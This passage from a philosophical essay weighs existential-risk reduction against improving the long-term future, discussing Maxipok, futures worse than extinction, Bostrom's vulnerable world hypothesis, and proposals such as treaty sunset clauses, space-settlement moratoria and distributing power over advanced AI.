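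The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is enormously better than almost any other likely use. If so, a future either produces the best thing, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", or is worth very little by comparison. They warn against supporting this claim with the fact that most *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless, because arrangements that are rare among the possible ones, such as cars, can still be likely when people set out to make them.

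The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by nearly ten years that are neither good nor bad. Few people would clearly prefer the three days, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. However, people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

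People who value variety have a separate reason to doubt this. If repeated experiences are worth less, no single good could fill the universe and still be so much more valuable than everything else.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if one of these defences were right about a single society, several societies might share the future. If half the stars went to a group that used them as well as possible and half to a group that wasted them, the future would be worth about half as much as it could be.

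One reader of *Against Maxipok* thinks division among enough groups could instead support Dichotomy. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 50% chance of using their share well, the total would be between 49% and 51% of the best possible about 95% of the time, and little besides extinction could change it much. But people could still raise the average before the division. If wider moral debate raised each group's chance from 50% to 51%, the future would be 2% more valuable, which is about as good as removing a 2% risk of extinction.

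Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. A person who gives equal weight to a theory with only two kinds of future and a theory with many kinds should expect many kinds. But if the best futures are far better on the first theory, that theory may dominate the calculation even if it is less likely. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning has no natural end. A theory on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than most would give way to one on which it is 100,000 times better, and then to one on which it is ten billion times better.

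Dichotomy is therefore doubtful, but Maxipok doesn't need it to be strictly true. Another reader says that a heuristic can't be false, and that we should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, according to a further comment, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future.

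This is a good reason to be wary of promoting particular values. It is a weaker objection to preserving diversity, because governments with opposed values could all want a guarantee that none of them will permanently set the values of the others.

### How much there is to gain

Forethought illustrates the relative size of the two problems by supposing that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving future would be worth 10 points if the best feasible one is worth 100. Making survival certain would gain 20% of 10, or 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% of 90, or 72 points, 36 times as much.

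More generally, let S be the chance of survival and F the value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best possible. Ensuring survival gains (1 − S) × F, and making the surviving future as good as possible gains S × (1 − F). The second gain is larger whenever S is greater than F. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites Ord's estimate that total existential risk this century is 16%. On that estimate, S is 84%, so improving the future is the larger problem unless surviving futures are likely to be more than 84% as good as possible. The argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

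A larger problem may also be harder to solve. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) considers how tractable and neglected each problem is, and concludes only that the two have comparable priority. The 72 points also include everything that could make the future better, from happier lives to wiser laws. Preserving diversity would have to account for two of those points to match the gain from certain survival. That is a small share, but nobody has shown that diversity contributes that much.

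### Futures worse than extinction

If extinction is worth 0, a future full of suffering is worth less than 0. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "Infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Suppose someone can use a device that will either end this civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make it ten times as large. If the larger civilisation is ten times as bad, the device is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%.

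They find it fairly plausible that the larger hell would be ten times as bad, even though a utopia ten times as large doesn't seem ten times as good. So value might have an upper limit but no lower one. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is already near the upper limit, while suffering gets worse with every system that contains it, even a tiny chance of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who believes value has an upper limit might then have reason to welcome extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

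Suffering matters for the world government even under less extreme assumptions. Suppose the government also has a 1% chance of locking in a future worth −500. Its expected value then falls from 95 to about 89 (0.99 × 95 − 0.01 × 500). That 1% chance lowers expected value by more than the 1% risk of extinction that the government was meant to remove.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that the future will contain many lives worse than death, because people could choose to end such lives. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But a cruel regime could also prevent its victims from dying, and animals or conscious machines might be unable to choose death.

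Diversity can make it more likely that some star systems are filled with suffering, but less likely that all of them are. Suppose that a single government of 1,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of filling them all with suffering. If 1,000 independent governments each have the same chance of doing so in their own system, the expected amount of suffering is the same, but there is a 63% chance that it fills at least one system and almost no chance that it fills them all. People who most want to avoid the worst case should prefer many governments, as long as they can accept that the victims in one system may be impossible to rescue.

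### Whether someone else would replace humanity

MacAskill thinks human extinction may not lead to the empty future assumed so far. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if that never happened, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

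If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. Preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first appears, provided the replacements would be as good as we are. In the world-government example, the government would have to reduce extinction risk by more than 20 percentage points, instead of 5, to be worthwhile.

Bostrom is less optimistic. He thinks a new intelligent species is far from certain to evolve, especially if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. He also thinks such a species might lack the qualities that make our future worth having. If the new species were only half as good as humanity, the government would have to remove more than 8 points.

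Replacement also makes a lasting lock-in look worse, because a civilisation that permanently occupied our part of the universe would keep everyone else out. On MacAskill's figures, and leaving aside the deaths themselves, a fixed world would have to be worth more than 75 to be better than extinction. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it depends on guesses about evolution and aliens that are supported by very little evidence.

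### The risk of free development

The world-government example assumes that the risk without a world government is small. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why it might be large. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

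Bostrom uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

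His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most important problems of coordination.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

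He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

Diversity of motives is therefore part of the danger, but making people more alike might not reduce it much. Bostrom points out that we don't know whether it would take one destructive person or many thousands to cause a catastrophe with a black ball. Because of this uncertainty, halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

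He therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious activity. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income. The world would also need global governance, because one country could endanger everyone by refusing to take part.

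If free development carries a 10% risk of extinction, its expected value falls to 90, and the world government in the example, worth 95, becomes the better choice. But if that government has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth 2, its expected value is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 2 = 85.7, which is worse than free development. Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis, and he gives no overall verdict.

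Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel illustrates the effect but isn't evidence that it is common. And if halving the number of destructive people would lower the risk only slightly, doubling that number should raise the risk only slightly.

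His alternative is to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid the most dangerous, and to work on deradicalisation. Bostrom also suggests limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it to anyone. These would protect against fewer dangers than a world government would, but they are a good place to start because they would hardly reduce diversity.

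The table shows how much extinction risk the world government would have to remove to be worthwhile. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Risk it must remove |
|---|---|
| Original example | More than 5 points |
| Lost diversity alone, costing 1% of the future's value | More than 1 point |
| Replacements half as good as humanity, with a 75% chance of appearing | More than 8 points |
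| A 1% chance of locking in a future worth −500 | More than 11 points |
| A 10% chance of a permanent tyranny worth 2 | More than 14 points |
| Replacements as good as humanity, with a 75% chance of appearing | More than 20 points |

### Three proposals

MacAskill and Assadi think that some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They want people who care about the long term to work on any event where good decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. *Against Maxipok* adds that preventing extinction is still just as valuable, but that more causes compete with it for priority.

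One proposal is to put reauthorisation clauses, which work like sunset clauses, in major treaties, especially those about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. People who fear that present values are wrong have the clearest reason to support this. Those who value ongoing change can also support it because it keeps institutions open to revision. Those who want permanent protections should object if a clause covers basic rights, since conscious machines could lose their protection from torture if a renewal vote failed. It would be safer to let claims to resources expire but not basic rights. If AI systems enforce a treaty, they must also enforce its expiry date.

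A temporary ban on settling or claiming space would give people time to decide how to divide it. The first division may be permanent if star systems are easy to defend. The delay would do little harm. Bostrom considers even several million years brief, since a civilisation would need billions of years to reach 1% of the resources available to it. But a ban could also delay self-sustaining colonies, and once humanity has those, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone. Ćirković calls settlement the strongest protection against almost all such risks, though he doesn't expect it soon. If a 50-year ban added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, it would have to make the future about 0.5% better to be worthwhile.

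The fear of moral error supports the ban most strongly. People who want permanent protections could use the time to agree on rights that every settlement must respect. Those who value change for its own sake have reasons both to oppose the ban and to support it, because new settlements might develop new ways of life, or the first settlers might fill the galaxy with copies of a single way of life.

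The last proposal is to distribute power over advanced AI so that no single country or company dominates. This appeals to people who fear moral error, because a single ruler's mistakes could be imposed on everyone, and to people who value change, because a single ruler could stop it. Supporters of permanent protections have more reason to hesitate. Bostrom warns that a technologically mature humanity might split permanently into competing factions, which might waste its resources on war or on a race to settle space. As a compromise, several powers could jointly control enforcement of a few basic protections, each with a veto over any additions. No power could then use the system to impose its values on the others, but any one power could block a new rule against a black ball.
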